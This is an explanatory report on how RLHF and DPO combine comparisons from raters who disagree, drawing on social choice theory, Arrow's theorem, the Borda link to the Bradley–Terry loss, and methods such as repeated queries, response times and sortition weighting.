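# Combining Feedback on AI Outputs from People Who Disagree

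## Human feedback, preference models and aggregation rules

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. Raters, also called labelers, compare answers the model has written, a second model learns to predict which answer they will choose, and the developer trains the first model to write answers that the second one scores highly. Researchers used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games before applying it to language models, and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. Raters often disagree, but the trained model still has one way of answering each prompt, so some step has to turn their conflicting judgments into a single target. Voting theorists have worked on that problem since the eighteenth century, and much recent research on combining feedback borrows from their field, social choice theory.

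RLHF is now one of several ways developers train a language model after its initial training on text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how they also use written examples to teach it to answer questions, and train it on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. People have little to disagree about when an answer can be checked, but most other choices, such as tone, length, how to treat a contested question and when to refuse, depend on people's preferences.

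### From a comparison to a trained model

A model's policy, $\pi(y \mid x)$, is its probability distribution over the possible responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. The developer draws a few responses from it and asks a rater which are better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI each ranked between four and nine responses per prompt. A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

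Next comes the reward model, usually a language model whose last layer now outputs one number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt and a response. The developer fits it by making the following loss small over all the comparisons, where $y^+$ is the response the rater chose and $y^-$ the one the rater rejected:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, so the loss is small when the chosen response scores well above the rejected one. The formula uses only differences in score, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues chose it so that answers written by their labelers scored zero on average.

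Finally the developer trains the policy to earn a high score without moving too far from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and the weight $\lambda$ on it is the KL penalty. Most papers call this weight β, but this report uses λ because β also denotes choice sharpness. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) was an early paper to use the penalty on language models. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, and a policy trained solely to maximize its score can end up producing responses that score well but that nobody would like.

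If the training works perfectly, the new policy $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$. Suppose two responses start out equally likely and the reward model scores one of them one point higher. That response gets 73% of their combined probability when $\lambda = 1$ and more than 99.99% when $\lambda = 0.1$. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a flaw in how the reward model combines judgments can look minor in the scores but become large in the trained policy.

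### Why combining judgments means choosing a rule

InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. What explains the remaining 27.4%?

Disagreement between labelers could be noise. In that case, one response really is better, everyone would see it with enough care, and conflicting labels are mistakes. Combining labels is then an estimation problem, like averaging several measurements of the same table. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that RLHF methods take this view, since they assume a true reward function that everyone's choices reflect with some error. But labelers may also disagree without anyone making a mistake, because they want different things from the model. For example, some people like a blunt answer and others find it rude.

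An agreement rate of 72.6% has at least two possible explanations. All labelers might share one view and each depart from it at random about one time in six, or, on every pair, five labelers in six might firmly hold one view and the sixth firmly hold the opposite. Ouyang and colleagues ran a somewhat better test, dividing their labelers into five groups, training reward models on four of them and predicting the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for labelers in the training groups. The groups were therefore alike, which fits the explanation of random departures, but a minority taste spread evenly over all five groups would have produced the same result. The labelers had also all passed one company's screening test, and Ouyang and colleagues claim only to have aligned the model with "a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and researchers.

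Where the difference in taste is real, more data will not resolve it. A developer who collects a million labels learns that the split is 60 to 40, more and more exactly, and still has to decide what a 60 to 40 split should do to the model. Voting theory has many answers to that and they conflict. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options: 4 voters rank them A, B, C; 4 rank them A, C, B; 9 rank them B, C, A; 4 rank them C, A, B; and 2 rank them C, B, A. Three well-known rules give three different winners:

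- The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A.
- Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places, which is C, and passes its votes on. A then beats B by 12 to 11.
- Ranked pairs looks at the head-to-head majorities (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), discards the narrowest of them, A over B, and reads off the order B, C, A.

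Nobody miscounted, and no voter was unsure. The winner depends on the rule.

A developer who fits a reward model to pooled comparisons has also chosen an aggregation rule, perhaps without realizing it. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe loss functions in general as implicit aggregation rules. The loss above is closely related to the Borda count.

### Three families of assumption

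Every method for combining feedback starts from a preference model, which is an assumption about how raters choose among the responses they see. Most preference models belong to one of three families.

**One shared score.** The Bradley–Terry model, which underlies the reward-model loss, gives each response a score and makes the probability of choosing $y$ over $y'$ a logistic function of the gap:

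$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(\beta\,(r(y) - r(y'))\big)$$

Choice sharpness, $\beta$, is how reliably a rater picks the higher-scoring response. At $\beta = 0$ the rater picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows the rate of mistakes approaches zero. Reward-model training usually sets $\beta$ to 1 and lets the scale of the scores adjust to fit the data. The formula is restrictive because it requires odds to multiply. If A beats B three times out of four (odds of 3 to 1) and B beats C three times out of four, then A must beat C nine times out of ten (odds of 9 to 1).

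**A distance from a personal ideal point.** Here each rater $i$ has a point $u_i$ in some space, each response has a point $z_y$ in the same space, and the rater prefers whatever is nearer:

$$y \succ_i y' \iff d(u_i, z_y) < d(u_i, z_{y'})$$

The distance $d$ is normally a metric, meaning that it is the same in both directions, is zero only between identical points, and is never greater than the total distance through a third point. If the space has one dimension, answer length, a rater whose ideal is 200 words prefers an answer of 250 words to one of 600, while a rater whose ideal is 700 words prefers the reverse. The same formula explains both preferences, so the model does not have to treat either rater as mistaken. In versions with noise, a rater is more likely, but not certain, to prefer the nearer response. A related approach, the opinion map, places raters in a low-dimensional space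 based on their agree and disagree votes.

**Nothing beyond the table of win rates.** The most cautious option is to record, for each pair of responses, the share of raters who choose one over the other, and to assume no scores and no space behind it:

$$P(y \succ y') = \text{the share of raters } i \text{ for whom } y \succ_i y'$$

Leaving ties aside, the only built-in constraint is that $P(y \succ y')$ and $P(y' \succ y)$ add up to 1. Subtracting one from the other gives the majority margin. Halpern and colleagues note that most of the methods they survey take only the table of these probabilities as input. This table loses much of the information in the raters' preferences. If half the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, every entry is 50%, just as it would be if the raters had no preference and picked at random.

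Some of these assumptions are about how one person chooses, and some are about how people resemble each other.

| Family | Assumption about a single rater | Assumption about the population |
|---|---|---|
| One shared score | Errs at random, and less often when the gap in score is large | Everyone has the same scores and the same choice sharpness |
| Ideal point | Prefers the nearer response | Everyone sees the responses at the same points and measures distance alike; only the ideal points differ |
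| Win rates only | Can choose between any two responses | None about how people resemble each other, though the sampled raters must stand for the rest |

The Bradley–Terry model can hold exactly for every rater and still fail for the population if raters have different scores. Suppose half the raters pick A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. Under the model, the odds multiply, so these raters pick A over C 98.8% of the time. The other half have no preference and pick at random. When the two halves are pooled, A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and A beats C 74.4% of the time. A single set of scores that matched the two 70% figures would predict 84.5% for A over C.

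Economists usually justify utility functions with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which shows that an agent whose choices among gambles meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if maximising the expected value of some numerical utility. This theorem also applies only to a single agent. Lambert adds that even individual raters fit its conditions poorly, because their preferences drift over time and shift with how an interface displays the options.

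### Two populations

Two small invented populations illustrate these differences. In each, raters compare three responses, A, B and C, to a single prompt. Each rater has a fixed ranking and follows it without error.

In the **Majority population**, 60% of raters rank the responses A > B > C and 40% rank them B > C > A. The table gives the share of raters who choose the row response over the column response.

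| Majority population | over A | over B | over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 60% | 60% |
| **B** | 40% | – | 100% |
| **C** | 40% | 0% | – |

A is the Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each of the other responses. It wins both comparisons by 20 points. But the 40% who disagree rank A last, and the rankings don't measure how strongly they object. Everyone in the table prefers B to C.

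In the **Cyclic population**, 40% of raters rank the responses A > B > C, 35% rank them B > C > A, and 25% rank them C > A > B.

| Cyclic population | over A | over B | over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 65% | 40% |
| **B** | 35% | – | 75% |
| **C** | 60% | 25% | – |

Suppose most raters prefer response A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. This is a majority cycle, and there is no Condorcet winner because each response loses to another by a majority.

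Each of the three rankings in the Cyclic population is consistent, but the three majorities consist of different people. The 65% who prefer A to B are the raters who rank A > B > C or C > A > B. The 75% who prefer B to C are those who rank A > B > C or B > C > A. The 60% who prefer C to A are those who rank B > C > A or C > A > B, which leaves out the largest group, A > B > C. No rater belongs to all three majorities, so nobody holds the circular view that the population as a whole seems to hold. Real raters are less consistent, but these invented ones are error-free so that any problem in the combined result comes from the aggregation.

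### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule for combining people's rankings into one collective ranking could meet a few basic conditions. The rule should work for whatever rankings people have and always return a ranking without cycles. If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking should put A above B (unanimity, also called Pareto optimality). Whether A ends up above B should depend only on how each person ranks A against B, not on where they put a third option, C (independence of irrelevant alternatives). Arrow proved that with three or more options, the only rules that meet all these conditions are dictatorships, in which the collective ranking copies one particular person's preferences regardless of what anyone else prefers.

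The theorem applies to a reward model if its inputs are rankings, because a list of scores is also a ranking. At least one of the theorem's conditions must therefore be dropped, and Conitzer and colleagues report that independence is the usual choice. The Borda count, for instance, drops it but keeps a weaker version, which the online textbook chapter *Aggregation* explains. Under this version, the choice between A and B may depend on which of the two each person prefers and on how many other options each person places between them. This seems a минor drawback in elections but a more serious one for language models, because the other options are whatever responses the developer happened to sample, and a different sample could reverse the order of A and B even if no rater changed their mind.

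But the theorem applies only to rules that must work for every possible population, and many populations cause no difficulty. In the Majority population, for example, head-to-head majorities rank A first, then B, then C. If a developer has good reason to think that opinions on a question lie along a single line, with each rater liking responses less the further they are from that rater's favourite point, the developer can rule out cycles in advance and use methods that would be unsafe in general.

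Arrow's theorem also assumes that raters provide only rankings. If they could report how strongly they feel, on a scale that means the same for everyone, the proof would no longer apply. Whether such a scale exists is an old dispute that also applies to RLHF. The theorem covers rules that return a ranking, and Conitzer and colleagues mention a similar theorem for rules that return a winner. A policy, however, assigns probabilities to responses, and the theorem as Arrow stated it does not cover rules that return a mix of responses, such as maximal lotteries.

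People who disagree need not all share one model. Conitzer and colleagues compare them to a group of friends who cannot agree on a restaurant and might do better to split up. Separate models for separate groups would remove much of the need to aggregate, but the same paper lists drawbacks: the split may divide people needlessly, the systems may come into conflict with each other, and some institutions, such as a national government, may need one system for everybody. Many people also care about what a model tells others, which *Aggregation* calls having nosy preferences. Someone who thinks that no one should get bomb-making instructions from a chatbot gains little from a personal version that declines to provide them.

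## What to ask raters and what their answers can reveal

A record in a typical preference dataset contains a prompt, two responses and a rater's choice between them. It often has no rater ID, so a developer cannot tell whether two labels came from the same person. With enough of these records, the developer can estimate the win rate between any two responses very precisely. But win rates don't measure how strongly people prefer one response to another, and a response's average utility depends on that strength.

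### Two populations with the same win rate

Suppose raters compare responses $y$ and $y'$, and each follows the Bradley–Terry model with $\beta = 1$. In one population everyone prefers $y$ by 0.405 units of utility. Since $\sigma(0.405) = 0.6$, they choose $y$ 60% of the time.

In another population, 80% of raters prefer $y$ by 1.09 and choose it about three times in four. The other 20% prefer $y'$ by 5 and almost never choose $y$. Together they also choose $y$ 60% of the time:

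$$0.8\,\sigma(1.09) + 0.2\,\sigma(-5) \approx 0.599 + 0.001 = 0.60$$

In the first population, the average utility of $y$ is 0.41 higher than that of $y'$. In the second, $y'$ has the higher average utility, because the average advantage of $y$ is $0.8 \times 1.09 - 0.2 \times 5 \approx -0.13$. A developer who sees only anonymous single comparisons gets the same data in both cases, however many raters answer. How much average utility the developer can lose as a result depends on choice sharpness.

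The problem is that the logistic function flattens as the gap in utility grows. Widening a gap from 1 to 2 raises the chance of choosing the better response from 73% to 88%, but widening it from 5 to 6 adds less than half a percentage point. Even if the minority above preferred $y'$ by 50, the win rate would barely change. Halpern and colleagues explain that such pairs of populations exist whenever the win probability is not a straight-line function of the gap. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that with at least two responses, two types of rater and any continuous choice model, no method can learn the ranking by average utility without some information about who gave which answer.

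Shirali and colleagues argue that comparisons leave a developer few alternatives to aiming for average utility. Adding 10 to all of one rater's utilities changes none of that rater's choices, but it can change who counts as worst off. They prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of utilities can rank responses the same way for every set of utilities that fits the raters' choices. They take equal weights as the default, though they accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off has to learn or assume the zero point of each rater's utility scale.

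Other ways of collecting feedback fill different gaps in the win rate.

| What the developer collects | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The same comparison twice from one rater | Whether disagreement is lasting or random | Strength of preference, unless the developer assumes a model of mistakes |
| Different comparisons from one rater | Which tastes go together | Whether some raters care more about everything |
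| The best of three, or a full ranking | Which responses compete for the same supporters | The size of the gaps |
| A "no preference" option | How many raters have no strict preference | Whether they see a tie, cannot compare the responses or decline to answer |
| A rating of each response | The size of one rater's gaps | Whether raters use the scale alike |
| Agree or disagree votes | Whether a rater accepts a statement at all | Which of two acceptable statements the rater prefers |
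| Response time | Strength of preference | Whether a quick answer reflects conviction or haste |

### Asking the same rater again

The cheapest way to learn more from raters is to ask some of them the same question twice. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) describes three populations that all produce a 50% win rate. In the first, every rater has the same weak tendencies and picks at random. In the second, half the raters firmly prefer each response. In the third, nobody has a preference, but the form requires a choice. Anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish these populations, yet a developer might want to average out the randomness in the first, offer the second a choice of models, and ask the third a better question.

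Repeated questions separate random choice from lasting disagreement. Let $D_{\text{between}}$ be the chance that two different raters disagree on a pair, and $D_{\text{within}}$ the chance that one rater gives two different answers to it. Then

$$D_{\text{between}} - D_{\text{within}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\tau$$

where $\tau$ is the variance, across raters, of each rater's average answer, with the two choices coded as $+1$ and $-1$. If $\tau$ is zero, raters contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other.

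Asking raters to judge the same pair twice would show whether the disagreement behind InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement rate is random or comes from a firm minority. Labelers would change their answers about 28% of the time if it is random, and never if the minority is firm. Repeats also distinguish the two populations with the 60% win rate, because 52% of raters in the first would give the same answer twice, compared with about 70% in the second.

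But repeats don't measure average utility in general, because two answers per rater give only the mean and variance of the raters' choice probabilities, and average utility depends on the whole distribution. The formula also assumes that a rater's two answers are related only through the rater's lasting taste. If raters remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, their random choices will look like firm views.

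A "no preference" button identifies raters who have no preference and would otherwise be forced to choose. Saravanan and colleagues tested the button and repeated questions on synthetic data, giving their method 512 forced choices per question and between 2 and 64 answers of each richer kind. With repeats alone, the method confused raters who had no preference with raters choosing at random. With the button alone, it confused random choice with firm disagreement. It reliably distinguished all three cases only when it had both. The data came from the same model as the proofs, so the test shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but real raters may not satisfy them.

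### Two comparisons, or one choice among three

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) shows that one anonymous comparison per rater is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. This seems to contradict the impossibility result, but it relies on additional assumptions. The paper assumes that an embedding turns each prompt and response into a list of $d$ numbers, $\phi$, and that a rater's utility is the inner product $\theta \cdot \phi$, where $\theta$ is a unit vector describing the rater's tastes. It also assumes that the rater always picks the response with the higher utility, and that for any direction $q$, the developer can find two responses whose embeddings differ in that direction.

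If the developer asks each rater about a random direction, and $Q(q)$ is the share who choose the first response, the average taste vector is

$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{c_d}\,\mathbb{E}_q\big[\,Q(q)\,q\,\big], \qquad c_d \approx \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The average utility of any response is then $\bar\theta \cdot \phi$. The information about preference strength comes from changing a question slightly, so that the two responses differ in a slightly different direction. Raters with a weak preference may switch sides, but those with a strong one will not. No single rater has to answer both versions, because the change in the population's win rate shows how many would switch.

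This method works only because every $\theta$ has length 1, which gives each rater the same total amount of preference. If two raters differ only in that one cares five times as much about every feature, they give the same answers and the method counts them equally. That may be fair, but it is an assumption about raters that can't be tested with the comparisons. The factor $1/c_d$ also means that the estimate requires many raters when the embedding is large. By a rough calculation, learning the average taste vector to within 0.1 in a 1,000-dimensional embedding would take about 160,000 raters.

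With only one comparison per rater, the developer still cannot learn how unequal the results are. Suppose half the raters have tastes $\theta$ and the other half have exactly the opposite tastes, $-\theta$. Then, whatever $\theta$ is, the population splits evenly on every question and every response has an average utility of zero. The developer cannot distinguish responses that leave everyone indifferent from those that please one half and upset the other.

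Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the entire distribution of tastes. A single answer shows which half of the space a rater's taste vector lies in. The shares of raters in all possible halves together determine every feature of the distribution that would change sign if all raters' tastes were reversed. The product of two answers from the same rater would not change under that reversal, so it supplies the missing features. The result also holds when raters make mistakes that follow the Bradley–Terry model. One question per rater is also enough if it asks whether a preference exceeds a fixed strength, for almost any choice of that strength. But the developer must then control the size of the difference between the responses as well as its direction, and all raters must mean the same thing by "strongly".

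Halpern and colleagues report that Chidambaram and colleagues found the same pattern in a linear model with Bradley–Terry raters. In that model, one comparison per rater is not enough to support a goal that accounts for inequality, but two are enough to identify the distribution of raters under mild structural conditions. An and Du describe the same work as a case for "ternary" or otherwise richer feedback, which is compatible because picking the best of three responses gives the results of two comparisons.

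Asking raters to choose among three outputs also helps in other models. Halpern and colleagues credit Cherapanamjeri and colleagues with showing that, when hidden utilities drive choices and some structural conditions hold, best-of-three questions identify essentially everything. For example, they can separate a population split evenly between A > B > C and C > B > A from one that picks at random, which win rates cannot do. The divided population never picks B as the best of the three, while people choosing at random pick it a third of the time. A full ranking also contains this information, but developers usually break rankings into separate pairs before training, and they lose the information if they then drop the rater's ID.

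### Response times

People tend to decide faster when they care more. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use this to estimate average utility from anonymous raters who each answer one question. They assume a drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to describe quick decisions. In this model, evidence accumulates in the rater's mind as a random walk that drifts toward the preferred response at a speed $v$ equal to the gap in utility between the two responses. The rater chooses one response if the walk reaches $+b$ first and the other if it reaches $-b$ first. The choice then follows the Bradley–Terry model with $\beta = 2b$, and the response time gives extra information about $v$.

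In the second population above, this model predicts that choices of $y'$ take 28% less time on average than choices of $y$, because about half of the choices of $y'$ come from people with very strong feelings. In the first population, it predicts that the two choices take equally long. So a developer who records response times can distinguish the populations without knowing who the raters are.

The estimator codes each choice as $+1$ or $-1$, multiplies it by a weight computed from the response time, and averages the results. If $b$ is known, this gives the correct average utility gap in expectation, no matter how tastes vary across raters. The developer can estimate $b$ from the fastest answers if all raters share it. But a careless rater who decides on little evidence has a lower $b$ and will look like someone with strong feelings. Reading time is also a problem with language models, because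 a rater may spend two minutes reading a long answer and then decide easily. Echenique and colleagues discuss corrections for both problems.

Echenique and colleagues tested a method that uses response times as well as choices. Their data were 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. They compared the method's estimate, and an estimate from choices alone, with the average of models fitted to each participant separately. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the estimate using response times was within about 4 degrees of that average, compared with 6 or 7 degrees for choices alone. The gain is real but small, and the task involved almost no reading. They note that standard preference datasets for language models do not record response times, so nobody can yet run the same test on those datasets.

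### Training directly on identified answers

Many developers skip the reward model and train the policy on comparisons directly, most often with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO uses the fact that the best policy for a given reward also reveals the reward. The difference in score between two responses equals

$$h = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y')}$$

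so the developer can put $h$ into the Bradley–Terry loss and adjust the policy until it fits the choices. On pooled labels DPO has the same blind spot as a reward model, and it would set $h$ to 0.41 for both populations with the 60% win rate.

Shirali and colleagues offer a partial correction to the loss for datasets that link pairs of labels from the same rater. A model trained on these pairs can estimate how often one person would give the same answer twice, which roughly indicates how much utilities vary between raters. The corrected loss accounts for this variance by including one more term of a Taylor expansion. In a synthetic test with three types of rater, it moved the policy toward responses with higher average utility.

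The repair can also move the policy the wrong way. In the second population, it would raise the estimate from $+0.41$ to about $+0.69$, when the true figure is $-0.13$. The extra term assumes that opinions are spread symmetrically. If they were, disagreement would pull the win rate toward 50%, and the true average gap would be wider than it looks. But the spread in this population is lopsided, because a small minority holds a very strong view.

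With more information, exact training becomes possible. Suppose there is a known set of equally common types, and one rater of each type answers every question. If $\Delta_u$ is the utility gap for type $u$, then under the Bradley–Terry model

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose } y)}{P(\text{all choose } y')} = \prod_u \frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u}$$

The developer can therefore calculate the sum of the gaps, and so their average, from the unanimous answers alone. For example, a panel of five that matches the second population has four raters who prefer $y$ by 1.09 and one who prefers $y'$ by 5. All five choose $y$ 0.21% of the time and $y'$ 0.40% of the time. The log of the ratio gives a total gap of $-0.64$ and the correct average of $-0.13$. But the panel agrees on only about 6 questions in 1,000, and the developer has to throw away the rest.

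Shirali and colleagues study losses that, like DPO's, depend on the prompt and responses only through the trained and base policies. They prove that with more than three types of rater, all following the Bradley–Terry model, any such loss that leads to the best policy must ignore every question on which the types disagree. The alternative is to fit a separate reward model to each type, average their scores and relabel the data. This uses every answer but requires training and storing several models.

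They also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on a public chat dataset, replacing the real labels with those of three simulated types of rater: one that preferred long text, one short and one medium-length. Training on unanimous labels raised the policy's agreement with the true average from 67.4% to 71.7% of test cases. But they got a usable label for every pair by asking the simulated raters repeatedly until all three agreed, which would be the expensive part with real people.

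### Who answered, and how

These methods need data that record which rater gave each rating. PRISM, which Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, does this, as do Meta's Community Alignment data and OpenAI's collective-alignment data. In PRISM, people talk with language models, see several candidate responses at each turn and score each one numerically. The dataset also records raters' demographics, which *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) calls unusual for a public preference dataset. After cleaning, the paper's version of PRISM had 1,394 raters and 57,750 pairs of responses, or about 41 pairs per rater.

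Scores seem to show how strongly a rater prefers one output to another, which plain comparisons don't, but one person's 80 may be another's 60. Sana and colleagues compared scores only within one turn of one rater's conversation, and even there they counted any difference, however small, as a preference. This cautious approach turns the ratings back into plain comparisons.

Asking people to vote on statements can address a different kind of question, such as whether an AI model should follow a certain rule at all. In a 2024 project by Huang and colleagues, about 1,000 US adults proposed 1,127 rules for an AI model and cast 38,252 votes on them. The average participant voted on about 38 rules, or 3% of the total. If the votes had been spread evenly, only about one person would have voted on both rules in any given pair, which leaves little direct evidence about which opinions go together.

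### Weighting raters to match a population

Even complete information about the raters is misleading if they don't represent the population. In the Cyclic population, 40% of raters rank the responses A > B > C, and a 60% majority prefers C to A. Suppose the A > B > C group is more willing to take part and makes up 55% of the sample, with the other two groups shrinking in proportion. A then beats C by 55% to 45% and B by about 74% to 26%, so the cycle disappears and A looks like a Condorcet winner.

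Weighting each rater in the first group by 0.73 and everyone else by 1.33 would restore the true win rates. The developer can do this only if group membership correlates with something on record, such as age or religion. Weighting also doesn't solve the problem of preference strength, since the samples from both populations with the 60% win rate could already be representative.

Sana and colleagues tested two ways of making PRISM resemble the US adult population. Both use sortition, the method that selects citizens' assemblies by lottery within demographic quotas. They set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, and the largest panel that could meet them had 145 members. The Hard Panel method draws one such panel and trains only on its answers. The Soft Panel method keeps all raters and weights each by the probability $p_i$ that the lottery would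 select them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{145}\sum_i p_i L_i$$

Here $L_i$ is the average loss on rater $i$'s comparisons, so nobody gains influence by answering more questions.

They used DPO to train Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. GPT-5.2 then ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions by how well they followed 75 principles from the public vote that Huang and colleagues ran. At 8 billion parameters, the Hard Panel model beat a model trained on all of PRISM 61.8% of the time, compared with only 52.0% for the Soft Panel model. The Hard Panel model also won 57.6% of the time against a model trained on PRISM's own US-representative subset of 230 raters.

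Better representation probably doesn't explain most of the Hard Panel's lead. Sana and colleagues prove that its training objective, averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw, is identical to the Soft Panel's, yet the Hard Panel did much better. They drew only one panel, which may have been lucky. They also trained every model for the same number of steps, so the Hard Panel model saw each of its 5,737 pairs about 20 times, while the model trained on everything saw each pair twice. When they cut the steps to even out how far the models moved from their starting point, the order stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly. That makes overtraining a less likely explanation, but the lead could still be due to luck, which drawing several more panels would test.

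The Soft Panel's small lead may come partly from limiting the influence of prolific raters. It weights each rater by their selection probability, while the model trained on all of PRISM gives more weight to people who contributed more pairs. A panel can also meet its quotas without resembling the population in other ways. Only 56 of the 145 people on the "US" panel were recorded as being in the United States.

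## Fitting one reward score to everyone's comparisons

When raters want different things, no single set of scores explains all their choices, but a reward model fitted to their pooled comparisons still gives each response a score. A short calculation shows what that score measures.

### The loss ranks responses by Borda score

Take a single prompt and suppose the developer has unlimited comparisons. Let $D(y)$ be the share of comparison candidates that are response $y$, with the two candidates in each comparison drawn independently. Averaged over raters, the Bradley–Terry loss is

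$$L(r) = -\sum_{y,\,y'} D(y)\,D(y')\,P(y \succ y')\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big)$$

Suppose also that each response's score can be set independently of the others. Real reward models compute every score with the same parameters, and this restriction can make a model score one response above another that everyone prefers.

To find the minimum, consider how the loss changes as $r(y)$ rises. Each pair $(y, z)$ appears twice in the sum, once for the raters who chose $y$ and once for those who chose $z$. The slope of $\log \sigma(t)$ is $1 - \sigma(t)$, so if $\sigma$ stands for $\sigma(r(y) - r(z))$ and $P$ for $P(y \succ z)$, the two terms together contribute

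$$-P\,(1-\sigma) + (1-P)\,\sigma = \sigma - P$$

Summing over all $z$ gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)} = D(y) \sum_z D(z)\,\Big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) - P(y \succ z)\Big]$$

At the minimum this is zero for every response, so

$$\sum_z D(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = \sum_z D(z)\,P(y \succ z)$$

The right-hand side is the Borda score of $y$, its average win rate against the candidates. The left-hand side is the average win rate that the fitted scores predict, and it is the same strictly increasing function of $r(y)$ for every response. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher fitted score, so the reward model ranks responses exactly as the Borda count does.

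The result is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace the last equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on calculating tournament results. Bradley and Terry found it independently in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. They all assumed that the contestants really had strengths of the Bradley–Terry kind. In 2009 Anderson and colleagues stated the link to Borda's voting rule in nearly its present form. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, brought the result to RLHF. They prove it for any "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which instructions the rater was following. The ranking also stays the same when developers add a penalty on large scores to the loss, as they often do.

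### The two populations under a single score

In the Majority population, the Borda scores against the other two responses are 0.60 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.20 for C. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although 60% of raters prefer A to both B and C. If the three responses are equally common among the candidates, the fitted scores are 0 for A, 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C.

In the Cyclic population, the Borda scores are 0.525 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.425 for C, and the fitted scores are 0, 0.07 and −0.27. B again scores highest, although 65% of raters prefer A to B.

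| Comparison | Majority, actual | Majority, fitted | Cyclic, actual | Cyclic, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% | 65% | 48% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% | 40% | 57% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% | 75% | 58% |

The fit matches each response's average win rate exactly but gets every individual comparison wrong. In both populations, it predicts that most raters prefer B to A, when most prefer A to B. The fitted scores for the Cyclic population are also close together, much as they would be if raters barely cared which response they got, so a developer looking only at the scores couldn't tell the two cases apart.

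DPO gives the same ranking, because it minimizes the same loss with $\lambda \log\big(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\big)$ in place of $r(y)$. Any set of scores corresponds to some policy, so DPO searches over the same scores and reaches the same minimum, provided the developer adds no further penalty and the comparisons cover every response. The Borda score then determines how much training multiplies each response's probability, so the response with the highest score can still be rare after training if the base policy almost never produces it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) also treat DPO and RLHF as equivalent in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. Without a limit on how far the policy may move from the base policy, both methods put all their probability on the Borda winner.

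### Is B a bad choice?

B arguably deserves to win in the Majority population, since everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% of raters rank A last. If every rater gets two units of utility from their first choice, one from their second and none from their last, B's average utility is 1.4 and A's is 1.2. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable responses over those backed by a narrower majority. This is attractive for a model that has to give everyone the same answer.

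Siththaranjan and colleagues make the connection with utility precise. If raters choose without error, the Borda score of $y$ is the share of candidates that a rater likes less than $y$, counting ties as half, averaged over all raters. Average utility uses the utilities themselves instead of these shares, so the two rankings can differ when some raters have extreme preferences. They agree if raters' utilities differ from the average only by independent noise that has the same distribution for every response and meets a mild condition on its shape.

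Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. A minority badly need the grants, but a single reward score fitted to everyone's comparisons hardly reflects the strength of that need, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. The same insensitivity limits the influence of people with extreme views, and the researchers warn that catering to those people could be dangerous.

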